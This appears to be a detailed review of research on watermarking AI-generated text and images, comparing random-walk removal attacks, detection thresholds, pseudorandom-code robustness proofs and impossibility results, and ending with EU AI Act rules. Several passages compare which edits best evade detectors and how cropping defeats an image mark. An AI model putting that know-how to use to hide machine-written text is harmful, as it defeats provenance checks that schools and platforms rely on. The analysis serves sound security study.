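Ten volunteers, most with a background in science or engineering, then compared successful texts with their originals, without knowing which was which. They reviewed up to 20 texts for each combination of scheme and edit, 289 in all, and passed the 117 (40.5%) they judged at least as good as the original. The team multiplied each success rate by the share of reviewed texts that passed to get an adjusted rate. For example, sentence edits against one scheme succeeded 74.7% of the time and 13 of 20 reviewed texts passed, giving an adjusted rate of 0.747 × 13/20, or 48.6%. The average adjusted rate over all combinations was 10.5%.

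These headline figures give equal weight to 21 combinations, including several that no sensible attacker would choose. Averaging over the three schemes for each kind of edit is more useful. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the measured time for one edit and one evaluation by the judge.

| Kind of edit | Success at best moment | Success at end | Success at end, after review | Minutes per walk |
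|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random word | 42% | 26% | 2% | 16 |
| One word, chosen where many would fit | 14% | 9% | 0% | 19 |
| Six tokens in a row | 34% | 24% | 11% | 7 |
| One sentence | 71% | 50% | 25% | 5 |
| One sentence, then the rest adjusted | 28% | 21% | 12% | 59 |
| Whole document written again | 9% | 8% | 6% | 51 |
| Many passages paraphrased together | 58% | 45% | 17% | 357 |

Sentence edits worked best in all three columns and were the quickest. An attacker who used only sentence edits would have succeeded about half the time at the end of the walk, and about a quarter of the time after review. Using the best edit for each scheme raises the average adjusted rate to 30%, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the best edits were chosen after seeing the results.

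The adjusted rates are based on small samples. If 13 of 20 texts pass review, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%, so the adjusted rate, estimated at 48.6%, could be between 30% and 63%.

Rewriting the whole document did surprisingly badly, given that an unmarked model supplied all the new wording. This editor changed about 138 of the text's 650 words per step, so it kept most of the wording each time. The paraphrasing experiments discussed earlier found that a model that repeatedly rewrites its own output can also settle into a few recurring versions. Either effect could preserve some of the original word choices, but Harel-Canada and colleagues didn't test this.

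### Two schemes with swapped labels

The figures for individual schemes need care because the tables in the published paper are inconsistent. The table of attack results gives watermarked text an average starting score of 5.32 under SIR and 0.28 under KGW, but the table describing the texts before the attack swaps these two values. The earlier preprint by Harel-Canada and colleagues has the same inconsistency.

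The second table is probably right. KGW's detector reports a z-score, which should have a standard deviation of about 1 on unmarked text, and that table gives 1.05 for KGW and 0.07 for SIR. KGW's detector is also faster, at 0.15 seconds per text against 5.78 for SIR's, which makes sense because SIR must run a second model to work out the meaning of the text. The quality measures in the extended results follow the same pattern, so the labels on whole rows seem to be swapped.

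If so, the highest adjusted rate in the study, 48.6% for sentence edits, belongs to KGW, although the paper lists it under SIR. The overall averages and the table above are the same either way, because they combine all three schemes.

In the rows that probably belong to SIR, the average final score and the success rate also seem to conflict. For edits that change one sentence and then adjust the rest, the average final score is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.21, yet only 7.8% of the walks count as successes. The average could hardly be that low if 92% of the texts had ended above the threshold. The two figures may cover different sets of texts, or the success rates for this scheme may be too low.

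Adaptive was the hardest scheme to beat, and neither kind of single-word edit ever succeeded against it. Its detector scores text from 0 to 100, with averages of 99.3 for watermarked text and 49.4 for unmarked text. Random word edits lowered the watermarked average to 70.4, which closed 58% of the gap between the two but was still far above the threshold of 56.2. Paraphrasing many passages together closed 82% of the gap and succeeded 45% of the time.

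Adaptive was robust, but detection took four minutes per text, and its texts had 16 grammar errors on average, compared with 3.7 for unmarked text from the same model. A few badly garbled texts account for much of the difference, including one with more than 250 errors and capital letters scattered at random through its words. Harel-Canada and colleagues kept these texts because the scheme had produced them, and point out that an attack on such a text may well improve it.

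### How the threshold changes the success rate

For KGW, if the labels are swapped, the 2025 threshold is a z-score of 1.27, which is low because the unmarked texts scored −0.83 on average instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues used 1.645. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who invented the scheme, use and recommend 4, so both sets of experiments required the attacker to bring the score lower than the inventors' threshold would.

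A low detection threshold makes watermarks look more robust than they would be in use. Few schools would accept a false positive rate of 2.3%, and once a provider raises the threshold to reduce that rate, some texts that counted as failed attacks will escape detection. Harel-Canada and colleagues show this in an appendix, where attack success rates rise as the threshold moves from zero to three standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

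The choice of detection threshold could matter a lot for KGW. The average final score was between 0.5 and 3.3 for each of the seven kinds of edit, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the average attacked text in every case. With a threshold of 1.27, it would miss the average text for only two of the seven.

Six-token edits brought the score below 1.27 in 37.4% of cases and left an average of 1.57. If the final scores followed a bell curve, about 53% of the texts would fall below 1.645 and about 99% below 4. The true distribution may have a long tail of texts on which the walk got stuck, which would lower the 99% figure. The reported average still implies that at least 60% would fall below 4, assuming that the successful texts didn't score lower on average than unmarked text.

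For Adaptive, raising the threshold from two to three standard deviations raises the cutoff score from 56.2 to 59.5. The average text after many-passage paraphrasing scored 58.6, so it would no longer be detected. The false positive rate would be about 1 in 740, still much too high for a large university.

The finding that many attacks damaged the text still holds. The 10.5% figure combines a detection rate, which depends heavily on the threshold, with a quality rate, which doesn't directly depend on it. At a threshold of 4, the attacker could also stop earlier, and reviewers would find less damage after a shorter walk.

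### What the reviewers rejected

Reviewers passed only 5 of the 61 successful texts produced by single-word edits. They passed 28 of the 60 produced by sentence edits, and 20 of the 28 in which a model had rewritten the whole document. A small model that fills one gap at a time can introduce grammar errors and odd words, which can accumulate throughout a text over 1,000 steps.

Nineteen reviews included comments, which often mention errors that a careful reader would catch at once. One comment noted that Emilie, a love interest who should have been a barista, had become a waitress, and another complained that her name had changed to Gil. A spring festival had turned into Bastille Day, and a news report placed a climate summit in 2113. Some reviewers disliked both versions.

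The theorem lets the attacker change anything the prompt leaves open, but several of these errors break the prompt's explicit instructions, so an exact quality oracle would have rejected the texts. InternLM accepted them, which is consistent with its modest accuracy on the Sandcastles benchmark.

But the review may also overstate the damage, because it counts any preference for the original as a failure. Suppose an attack produced texts exactly as good as the originals, and reviewers called a third of the pairs ties and otherwise chose at random. They would then prefer the original in a third of the pairs, so the attack would appear to damage a third of the texts. Having reviewers compare pairs of unedited answers to the same prompt would show how large this effect is.

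The adjusted rate also assumes that the attacker hands in whatever the walk produces. But a student can read the result, discard it if it is bad and run the walk again, which takes about five minutes with sentence edits. This student cares about the share of good texts that escape detection. In the separate comparison of judges described earlier, people found that 47.8% of texts kept their quality after 150 sentence edits guided by InternLM. If those texts are comparable to the ones in the main attack, about 48% of all walks gave a good text and about 25% gave a good text that also escaped detection, so slightly more than half of the good texts would escape.

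The student still can't tell which half a particular essay belongs to. A one-in-two chance of being caught may be enough to deter someone who could be expelled. It would hardly deter a propagandist who posts thousands of articles from disposable accounts and loses little when a detector flags some of them.

### Why the two headlines differ

The six-token edits allow a fairly direct comparison, because Harel-Canada and colleagues took them from the 2023 attack and used a version of the same editing model. The average KGW score fell from 6.24 to 1.63 in the 2023 tests and from 5.32 to 1.57 in the 2025 tests, if the 2025 rows that start at 5.32 do belong to KGW. Zhang and colleagues called their result a successful removal. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 37.4% of their walks as successes, or 60.7% when each walk is judged at its best point, and included the lower figure in an average that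 shows watermarks to be robust.

The two averages aren't strictly comparable, since the first leaves out failed attacks and benefits from early stopping. The 2025 texts were also more than three times as long. In a text of 200 tokens, 200 edits of six words can replace each word about eight times, while the 250 six-token edits in the longer texts changed each word about three times at most. An equally thorough walk on the longer texts would have needed several hundred more steps, and would probably have removed more of the signal and lowered quality further.

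The two studies also differed in how much quality loss counted against an attack. In the first, GPT-4's verdict counted against an attack only if it strongly preferred the original. In the second, the human reviewers' verdict counted against it if they preferred the original at all. An attack that leaves most texts slightly worse would therefore look almost harmless in the first study and mostly unsuccessful in the second, even if both evaluated the same texts.

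The 2025 study gives better evidence about how often an attack works from start to finish, because it counts failures, ends its walks without using the detector and has people judge the results. But its average is a poor estimate of what a competent attacker can achieve, because it mixes good and bad methods and uses a threshold that few providers could accept. The 2023 study shows that a walk can lower a short text's score enough that a detector set to avoid false positives would usually miss it. It does not show that this happens reliably or without any loss of quality.

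### A 2026 comparison and the cost of the walk

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, used a random walk as a baseline for their own removal method. The walk rewrites short passages with a weaker unmarked model and keeps the changes that pass a quality check. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of unmarked texts and measured the share of watermarked texts it caught before and after the walk.

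| Scheme | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 92.8% | 56.7% |
| DIPMark | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| ITS-Edit | 83.5% | 53.6% |
| AAR | 95.9% | 24.2% |
| Exp-Edit | 85.9% | 24.0% |

For KGW, about 43% of the attacked texts escaped detection, including the 7% that the detector would have missed anyway. This is close to what the two earlier studies imply for edits of a few words at a similar false positive rate. The 2023 averages suggest about half, and the 2025 figures suggest 37% to 53%, depending on the threshold. The three teams' results for a short walk on this scheme are therefore fairly similar despite their different models and texts, though the teams describe the outcome very differently.

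The walk cut detection by almost three quarters for AAR and Exp-Edit, but by only about two fifths for KGW, DIPMark and ITS-Edit. The lowest detection rate after the walk was 24%, well above the 5% that a detector would flag if the watermark were gone. All three teams tested research schemes, and none tested SynthID-Text, which Google uses and Anthropic has adapted.

Wu and colleagues also found a clear loss of quality. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share of correct answers fell from 51.1% to 46.7%. This makes sense because changing a single number can make a correct solution wrong. On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, the average score fell from 4.10 to 3.61, a 12% drop.

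On GSM8K, producing and attacking the text took 4.4 times as long as only producing it, and on WritingBench it took 10 times as long. Wu and colleagues consider such slowdowns prohibitive for long texts and for uses that need an immediate answer. But a student can wait longer. If a model takes 30 seconds to write an essay, a tenfold increase means five minutes, about as long as a walk with sentence edits took in the 2025 tests. The extra time is a serious problem mainly with the slowest editors, such as the paraphraser that needs almost six hours per text, or for someone who wants to process millions of texts.

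The walk's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the details of the scheme, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the most efficient attack on any particular scheme. Wu and colleagues' removal method left 11% to 43% of texts detectable across the same five schemes, took about twice as long as ordinary generation, and scored higher than the walk on both quality tests.

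## Do more capable models favour the attacker?

Many of the attacks described above used small or old models as editors and judges. Zhang and colleagues expect progress to help the attacker more than the defender, because better models make better editors and judges, but they don't prove this formally. Edelman and colleagues add that a stronger model doesn't make a watermark any easier to embed. This is fairly convincing for watermarks in the choice of words, but less so for watermarks in the content, and the thought experiment that Zhang and colleagues use to support it has a large gap.

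### Asking for an answer with a particular hash

The hash function in this experiment turns a whole answer into a random-looking number from 0 to 2^256 − 1. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds the condition that the answer's hash must be below 2^256/N. Each good answer has a 1/N chance of qualifying, so on average one does. If exactly one does, the model has to give that answer whatever the secret key is, so it can't embed a watermark. The idea comes from Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who showed in the 1980s that random conditions can often reduce a puzzle's solutions to one.

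The prompt "Name a planet of the solar system" has eight good answers. The hash must then be below 2^253, so its first three binary digits must be zeros. A model can easily check all eight planets. Exactly one qualifies about 39% of the time, several do 26% of the time, and none does 34% of the time. If none does, the attacker can ask again with a random string (a "salt") added to the text before hashing, which gives every planet a new hash.

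It doesn't matter much if several answers qualify. The attacker picks the salt without knowing the key, so the chance that a given good answer both qualifies and triggers the detector is at most ε_pos/N. Adding this up over all the good answers gives

N · (ε_pos / N) = ε_pos

The attacker needs only a rough estimate of N. If the attacker makes the range 100 times wider, about 100 answers qualify and the bound becomes 100 · ε_pos, which is still only 0.3% at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

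Zhang and colleagues suggest finding N by binary search, widening or narrowing the range depending on whether the model finds an answer. This works only if the model finds an answer whenever one exists. If it fails once fewer than one answer in a million qualifies, the attacker will conclude that N is about a million, even if it is really 2^200. About 2^180 answers would still qualify at that point, which is plenty for embedding a watermark.

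### When could a model find the answer?

An essay with 200 places where either of two synonyms would do has 2^200 versions, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The hash now has to start with 200 zeros. Trying every version at a billion billion per second would take about 5 × 10^34 years. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2023 that models could not yet compute even simple hash functions. A model that can run code can now compute them instantly, but that hardly helps with so many versions to try.

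Whether a more capable model could do better depends on the hash. Cryptographers design functions such as SHA-256 so that the only way to get a chosen kind of output is to keep trying inputs. Nobody knows a useful shortcut, so even the best model has no real advantage over a simple program.

Zhang and colleagues also allow simpler hash functions, and some of these do have shortcuts. Suppose each digit of the hash records whether a certain group of the 200 places contains an odd or even number of second-choice synonyms, and the attacker picks odd or even at random for each group. Meeting 200 such conditions means solving 200 linear equations with 200 unknowns, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. With 190 conditions, about 1,000 versions usually meet them all, and the chance of detection is at most about 3%.

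However, this shortcut needs a list of the 200 places and their synonyms, and an attacker who had that list could erase the watermark by flipping a coin to choose the word at each place. In a real essay the choices also depend on one another, since the conclusion has to fit the argument. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving puzzles like this. Valiant and Vazirani used their random conditions to show that hard puzzles generally stay hard even if we know they have at most one solution.

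A difficult condition can also protect a watermark. Suppose an attacker needs an answer that meets such a condition, and a million good answers do, which is enough to embed a watermark. If the leading model can find these answers but the attacker's models can't, almost every random edit will break the condition, and the walk will never leave its starting point. This protection applies only when the attacker needs the condition, because one who added it just to defeat the watermark can ignore it afterwards.

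The thought experiment therefore shows that a model able to meet any condition could not keep its watermark, but not that ordinary progress leads to such a model. A provider could also have its model refuse requests that mention hashes, which would inconvenience very few people.

### Why a marked model can still act as judge

Edelman and colleagues give a more practical reason to expect that progress will help attackers. A watermark requires a reply that could be written in many ways, while a judge only has to answer "yes" or "no" or give a number.

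If there are m possible replies, the same union bound as for quality grades shows that the detector flags the reply with probability at most m · ε_pos, however the scheme works. At a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the limit is 0.006% for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.03% for a grade from 1 to 10.

An attacker can therefore use the best model on the market as a judge as soon as it is released, even if the provider watermarks all of the model's output. The best judges that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested were right about 77% of the time, but attackers today are not limited to those models.

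The limit applies to a single reply, but an attack needs many. A walk with 150 yes-or-no verdicts has 2^150 possible verdict sequences, so a provider could steer the walk through its choice of verdicts. When two versions were about equally good, the model would approve the edit only if it kept the detector's score high. Such cases are common, since people called most of the harmless edits in the Sandcastles benchmark ties. Each verdict would look reasonable, but the watermark would tend to survive. This only works if the provider can tell that it is judging an attack on its own text, and the attacker can avoid the problem by using an unmarked open model as the judge.

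The marked model is less useful as an editor, because the phrases it writes would bring back some of the watermark. The attacker could ask it to choose the best of four phrases, because that reply is short too, but would still need an unmarked model to write them.

### Does the attacker need the walk at all?

For most attackers, an unmarked editor means an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This leads to the objection that the result is trivial. A commenter on the LessWrong post *watermarking considered overrated* points out that anyone who wants to avoid a watermark can just use an open-source model. If that model writes as well as the marked one, the attacker can have it write the essay from scratch and doesn't need a random walk.

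Zhang and colleagues accept this point, and their definition of a strong watermark excludes such attackers. The theorem therefore matters only if the attacker's models are worse than the watermarked model but still good enough to suggest useful edits.

One way to measure this gap is to find how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability, and the research institute Epoch AI does it with its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists a visual reasoning test that uses photos of partly built furniture.

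| What the measure covers | Source | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, best US open-weight model, same day | Raschka | 177 days |
| General ability, average for early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Visual reasoning, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

The first row compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, with Claude Fable 5.1, which reached the same score three months earlier. Raschka notes that the labs may have had private models at that level even sooner. Those private models don't matter for watermark attacks, because nobody outside the labs has text from them to attack.

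The real gap may be wider than the general indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The largest open-weight models also need far more computing power than a home computer has, so some attackers will use smaller, weaker ones.

None of these tests measures how well a model writes a school essay. A student only needs an essay good enough for an A, and a model several months behind the leader can probably write one. The triviality objection seems right here, because the student can avoid the watermark by choosing a different model. The same goes for a propagandist who wants ordinary news stories. The walk is more useful for work in which the leading model is noticeably better, such as a long technical report, but it is also harder to carry out there because a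 weaker editor will damage the text more often.

Developers of open-weight models could make this option less attractive by watermarking their own models. *OpenStamp* (2026) proposes a watermark for this purpose. But people who have already downloaded an unmarked model can keep using it, so at first the change would affect only the newest models.

### What a defender gains from better models

Stronger models can make watermarks easier to embed, although Edelman and colleagues say they don't. A model that follows instructions well can add a watermark when asked, without help from the company that runs it. The organizers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used a method of this kind to look for machine-written peer reviews. According to *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, they detected 795, about 1% of all reviews.

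The same paper tested 14 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on three such instructions. The models had to favor words from a given set, favor words that begin with certain letters, or make the first letters of their sentences spell a given string. None produced both a reliable watermark and good writing on all three. With the instruction about first letters, the detector perfectly separated Gemini 3 Pro's marked text from unmarked text, but the marked text's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its words are to a language model, rose from 4.33 to 67.61.

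Special training improved detection much more than general ability did. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised the average detection rate from 10% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 34% to 97% for GPT-OSS-20B, both fairly small open models, while the writing stayed good.

Attackers could use this skill too. If a model can follow any instruction about its choice of words, an attacker can make up random instructions, each of which reduces the freedom that the provider's watermark needs. This is a milder version of the hashing experiment, and it doesn't require the model to find one answer among 2^200.

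The blogger Sean Goedecke also points out that a strong model could work out how to fit a watermark into its answer, but that this would take reasoning time away from the user's problem. Better models may leave less room for a watermark when a question has one best answer, because they settle on that answer more often.

Defenders can probably gain more from signals in a text's meaning. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), for example, proposes a meaning-guided watermark for models that reason before they answer. When a strong model explains an abstract idea, it may choose an example that a weaker model could reword but not replace. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* describes this problem for paraphrasers that are much weaker than the original writer. A random walk that uses such a paraphraser would leave any signal in the choice of example intact,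 as with the watermark in a story's plot.

This kind of protection depends on how far the attacker's editor is behind the marked model, and it doesn't grow just because both get better. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, attackers will have an editor about four months after a new model comes out that can replace the model's examples and arguments with equally good ones. The provider may have released a better model by then, but that model's watermark will be hard to remove only from work that the older model could not have done as well.

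## How can some watermarks be proved robust if strong ones are impossible?

Christ and Gunn (2024) proved in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that a text watermark can survive random changes to any fixed share of the text's bits below one half. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem that Zhang and colleagues had published a few months earlier, because the two theorems limit the attacker in different ways. The attacker in the robustness theorem can change only a certain share of the bits, but the result need not make sense, whereas the attacker in the impossibility theorem can change every word as long as the answer stays as good as it was.

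### A code that looks like chance

A generative model uses random numbers to choose its words. Christ and Gunn replace these numbers with a string that looks just as random but has a hidden structure. To see how a text can carry such a string, suppose the model writes bits instead of words, and let x be the next bit of the string. If the next bit of text should be 1 with probability p, and p is at most one half, this rule works:

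- If x is 0, write 0.
- If x is 1, write 1 with probability 2p, and otherwise write 0.

For p above one half, the same rule works with the roles of 0 and 1 swapped. If x behaves like a fair coin flip, the text gets a 1 with probability exactly p, so its quality doesn't suffer. For p up to one half, the text also matches x with probability 1/2 + p, which is 100% of the time when p is one half and 60% when p is 0.1. The detector can therefore treat the text as a rough copy of the string.

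The hidden structure is a list of parity checks, which serves as the secret key. Each check requires an even number of 1s across a few positions, such as 3, 17 and 42. For every answer, the provider draws a fresh random string that satisfies all the checks, then flips a few of its bits at random. The detector counts how many checks a text satisfies. A text unrelated to the key should satisfy about half of them, and a marked text satisfies more.

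The random flips protect the key, because without them an attacker with enough samples could find the checks by solving linear equations. Finding the checks despite the flips is closely related to learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Under this and similar assumptions, Christ and Gunn prove that no efficient test without the key can tell marked answers from unmarked ones, however many it examines. Cryptographers call such a watermark undetectable and the underlying code a pseudorandom code.

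### How much change the code tolerates

Suppose an attacker flips each bit independently with probability p. A check on t positions then still holds with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

If the key has r checks, the number that hold exceeds one half by this many standard deviations on average:

z = √r · (1 − 2p)^t

This is positive for every p below one half and zero at one half. A provider who expects 40% of the bits to flip can still detect the mark by using enough checks. But a text can't have more independent checks than it has bits, so tolerating more flips requires longer text.

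The random walk uses up this tolerance at a predictable rate. Christ and Gunn suggest turning text into bits by assigning each token in the vocabulary a random bit. When the walk redraws a word without the key, the new word's bit differs from the old one about half the time, so the share of flipped bits is about half the share of redrawn words. The last column of the table gives the number of three-position checks needed to keep the average z-score at 4.

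| Words redrawn | Steps per word | Bits flipped | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 10% | 61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 25% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 40% | 250,000 |
| 98% | 3.91 | 49% | 250 billion |

If each word supplies one bit, a 650-word text has at most 650 independent checks. Even if the text starts as a perfect copy of the string, its average z-score falls to 4 after about 400 accepted redraws, when roughly 46% of the words have changed. With this detector, the text would have to be longer than most novels for the mark to survive 40% flips. The theorem holds for every flip rate below one half, but only for "sufficiently" long text, and an essay may be much too short.

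Ordinary prose also uses up part of the code's error tolerance before anyone edits it, because the text often disagrees with the string where the next word is nearly certain. According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), the detector finds the mark as long as this initial disagreement and the attacker's changes together stay within that tolerance.

Small checks also survive noise better, because a single flip among a check's positions breaks it, but they are easier to find by trial and error. With ten positions per check instead of three, the provider would need about 17 million checks to tolerate 25% flips. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that the most robust version of one image watermark uses checks of size three. Its code has 16,384 bits, so there are only about 730 billion possible checks, and an attacker with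 enough time can try them all.

### Unlimited computing power, limited edits

Christ and colleagues also constructed a code that withstands a much stronger attacker. This attacker can insert and delete symbols as well as replace them, choose the most damaging places to do so, use unlimited computing time, and know the detection key. The mark survives if the share of edits stays below a fixed limit.

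Some watermarks can be proved robust because they use an error-correcting code, which keeps its codewords far apart. A string with a few edits stays close to its own codeword and far from the others, no matter how cleverly the attacker chooses the edits. The impossibility theorem differs from these robustness theorems in that it doesn't limit the number of edits. The attacker in its random-walk proof is weaker in every other respect.

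The share of edits that the watermark is guaranteed to survive can be very small. It scales roughly with the seventh power of the text's entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, so halving the entropy cuts the share by a factor of about 128. The watermark's undetectability also depends on a new conjecture, which the team supports with partial results. Christ and colleagues claim robustness only against a bounded number of edits, and they cite the impossibility theorem as the reason.

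### The limit for any code

Better codes can raise the tolerated share of changes, but only up to a point. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved where that point lies. Three of the five researchers, Danilo Francati, Daniele Venturi and Giuseppe Ateniese, also worked on the random-walk theorem. If the output is a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q, the critical share is

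α* = 1 − 1/q

For bits, this share is one half. No scheme with a low false positive rate can guarantee detection when the share of symbols changed independently exceeds this threshold by any fixed margin.

The proof considers an attacker who replaces every symbol with a random one. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so about 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. The result is a completely random string, independent of the key. A robust detector must flag it because it came from a marked output by permitted changes. But then the detector would also flag random strings that somebody picked without seeing any marked output, so it can't have a low false positive rate.

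A higher false positive rate doesn't help much. If the detector may flag up to 5% of unrelated strings, it must miss about 95% of the strings that this attacker produces.

This is the false positive argument from the random-walk theorem, applied to a walk that mixes in a single step. Francati and colleagues don't need a quality oracle or a mixing assumption, because their attacker doesn't have to preserve quality. For text, that makes the limit a weak constraint on the defender. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the critical share is 99.998%, and the attacker in the proof turns an essay into a random list of tokens. The theorem leaves open whether an attacker who has to produce a readable essay can succeed with fewer changes.

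The limit applies to a guarantee against every independent attack at the given rate. Some attacks that change more symbols are still easy to detect. If an attacker flips every bit, for example, a detector can look for the reversed pattern.

Francati and colleagues also show that codes can come arbitrarily close to the limit. Their example uses a random secret string as both the key and the codeword, and the decoder counts how many symbols of a candidate differ from it. If the string has 1,000 bits, an unrelated string differs from it in 500 places on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A decoder that accepts anything with fewer than 437 differences would tolerate flips in 43% of the bits and give a false alarm about 3 times in 100,000. With 100,000 bits, a decoder could tolerate flips in 49%.

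This decoder does much better than the parity checks at the same length because it is given the exact string to look for. But a provider who used the same string for every answer would bias the first word of each one in the same direction, and users could notice. Christ and Gunn avoid this by drawing a new string for each answer, so their detector has to work without being given the string.

### An image watermark that fails after a small crop

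Francati and colleagues tested whether the limit matters in practice by attacking the image watermark from *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024). The watermark works with image generators that gradually turn a grid of random numbers into a picture. It uses a pseudorandom code to set the signs of the 16,384 starting numbers. The detector runs the generator approximately backward to recover the signs, and gets about 10% of them wrong even when the picture is unaltered.

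Blur, noise and color changes raised the share of wrong signs to 26% at most. Heavy JPEG compression visibly damaged the pictures and raised it to 32%, but the mark remained detectable. Cutting 15 pixels from each side of a 512-by-512 picture and enlarging the rest to the original size left the picture looking almost the same, but made about half the signs wrong. In more than 1,000 tests of this change, the program that recovers the codeword failed every time.

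The experiment fits the theorem only loosely because, as Francati and colleagues acknowledge, a crop is not independent random noise. The signs also may not have become fully random. In the example they show, 48.07% of the signs were wrong, whereas unrelated signs would give 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. This picture therefore still matched its original string nearly five standard deviations better than chance. A detector that had stored the string could have found the match, but three-position parity checks could not, because detecting such a weak signal would take almost 5 billion of them.

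Much of the damage seems to come from misalignment. When the team cropped a picture and filled the missing border with black instead of enlarging the rest, only 16.7% of the signs were wrong. A detector that tried several crop sizes, shrank the picture to match and padded the border might therefore recover the mark. The walk is harder to undo because it replaces the marked material with new material, and realignment can't restore what was replaced.

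### Other proofs that watermarks can fail

Several other teams have proved impossibility results, and each relies on a different assumption about the attacker or the mark.

Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024), in *CLUE-MARK*, present an undetectable watermark for image generators and prove that no undetectable watermark can also be perfectly robust. By perfectly robust they mean that no efficient attacker can find an image of the same quality on which the detector gives a different verdict. The proof takes only a few lines:

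1. The provider marks an image with a secret key k.
2. The attacker makes up a new key, k′, and uses the same scheme and model to generate another image for the same prompt.
3. Because the watermark is undetectable, no efficient test without the keys can tell the two kinds of image apart, so they have the same quality.
4. If the provider's detector flags the attacker's image, it has flagged something made without the key k, which is a false positive.
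5. If the detector doesn't flag it, the attacker has an unmarked image of equal quality, and the scheme isn't perfectly robust.

The proof assumes that the attacker can run the model, but it doesn't require a random walk or a judge. The definition of a strong watermark excludes such an attacker, but the assumption is realistic for image generators that anyone can download.

Here "the same quality" refers to the average quality of images, whereas erasure, as Zhang and colleagues define it, has to match the quality of the particular answer the attacker started with. The difference is small because, if two answers come independently from the same distribution, the second is at least as good as the first at least half the time. An attacker with a quality oracle can therefore keep generating answers until one is at least as good as the original.

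In *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks*, Sato, Takezawa and colleagues (2023) use an eraser that replaces a marked text with the closest text that the unmarked model could have written. They assume that the watermark changes a text's meaning only slightly and that the detector never flags unmarked text. The replacement is then close to the marked text, and so similar in quality, and the detector can't flag it.

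The requirement of no false positives rules out any useful detector for a language model that samples from its full vocabulary. Such a model gives every text some tiny probability, including the marked ones, so a detector that never flagged a text the unmarked model could write would never flag anything. In an appendix, Sato and colleagues allow some false positives, but their eraser then needs the probability that the marked model produces each text. Zhang and colleagues object that this attacker needs unlimited time and samples from the original unmarked model. The random-walk attack needs neither, but its walk has to mix.

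Sato and colleagues also show why their theorem needs the assumption about meaning. Suppose the unmarked model answers one prompt with A and another with B, while the marked model answers both with C, which suits either prompt. An eraser that sees only C can't tell whether to replace it with A or B, and the wrong choice makes no sense as an answer. The researchers conclude that a watermark meant to last should change what a text says, and that essays are promising because an essay question has many good answers. The attacker in the random-walk theorem also sees the prompt, so this defense fails against that attacker if edits can lead from C to the right answer. Such edits might not exist when the mark is in a story's plot.

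Two further results, as described by Zhang and colleagues, cover image watermarks that change a picture very little. Zhao and colleagues proved that attackers can remove marks that a provider adds to a finished picture, as long as the marks stay within a small limit on how much they change it. Saberi and colleagues analyzed schemes whose marked pictures, even under a single key, have nearly the same distribution as unmarked ones. Their attack, diffusion purification, adds enough noise to obscure the small mark, then uses an image generator to clean up the picture. These proofs don't cover schemes that use the key to choose among quite different pictures, because the changes those schemes make aren't small.

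| Proof | What the attacker needs | What happens to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (Zhang and colleagues) | A quality judge and edits that mix | At least as good as the original |
| Coding limit (Francati and colleagues) | Random replacement of symbols | No guarantee |
| Fresh key (Shehata and colleagues) | The ability to run the model | Same as the model's usual output |
| Nearest unmarked text (Sato and colleagues) | Unlimited computing, knowledge of the unmarked model, and a mark that barely changes meaning | Small average loss |
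| Small marks on images | A way to add and remove noise, and a mark that barely changes the picture | Small change |

Only the random-walk proof covers every kind of mark, preserves quality and doesn't give the attacker an equally good model. To do this, it needs the mixing assumption, which has the least experimental support. Christ and Gunn's modest summary is that a marked model always gives some help to people who want unmarked text, because a random good answer is easier to find when you already have one.

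### What European law means by "robust"

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible." It also takes into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

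The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a way to show they meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. For images, sound, video and text in file formats that can carry metadata, signatories must normally use two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must add if the text is longer than 200 tokens. According to the code, this may be less reliable than marking very long text. To compensate, signatories may restrict the detector to verified expert users, which would also make it harder for attackers to know when to stop.

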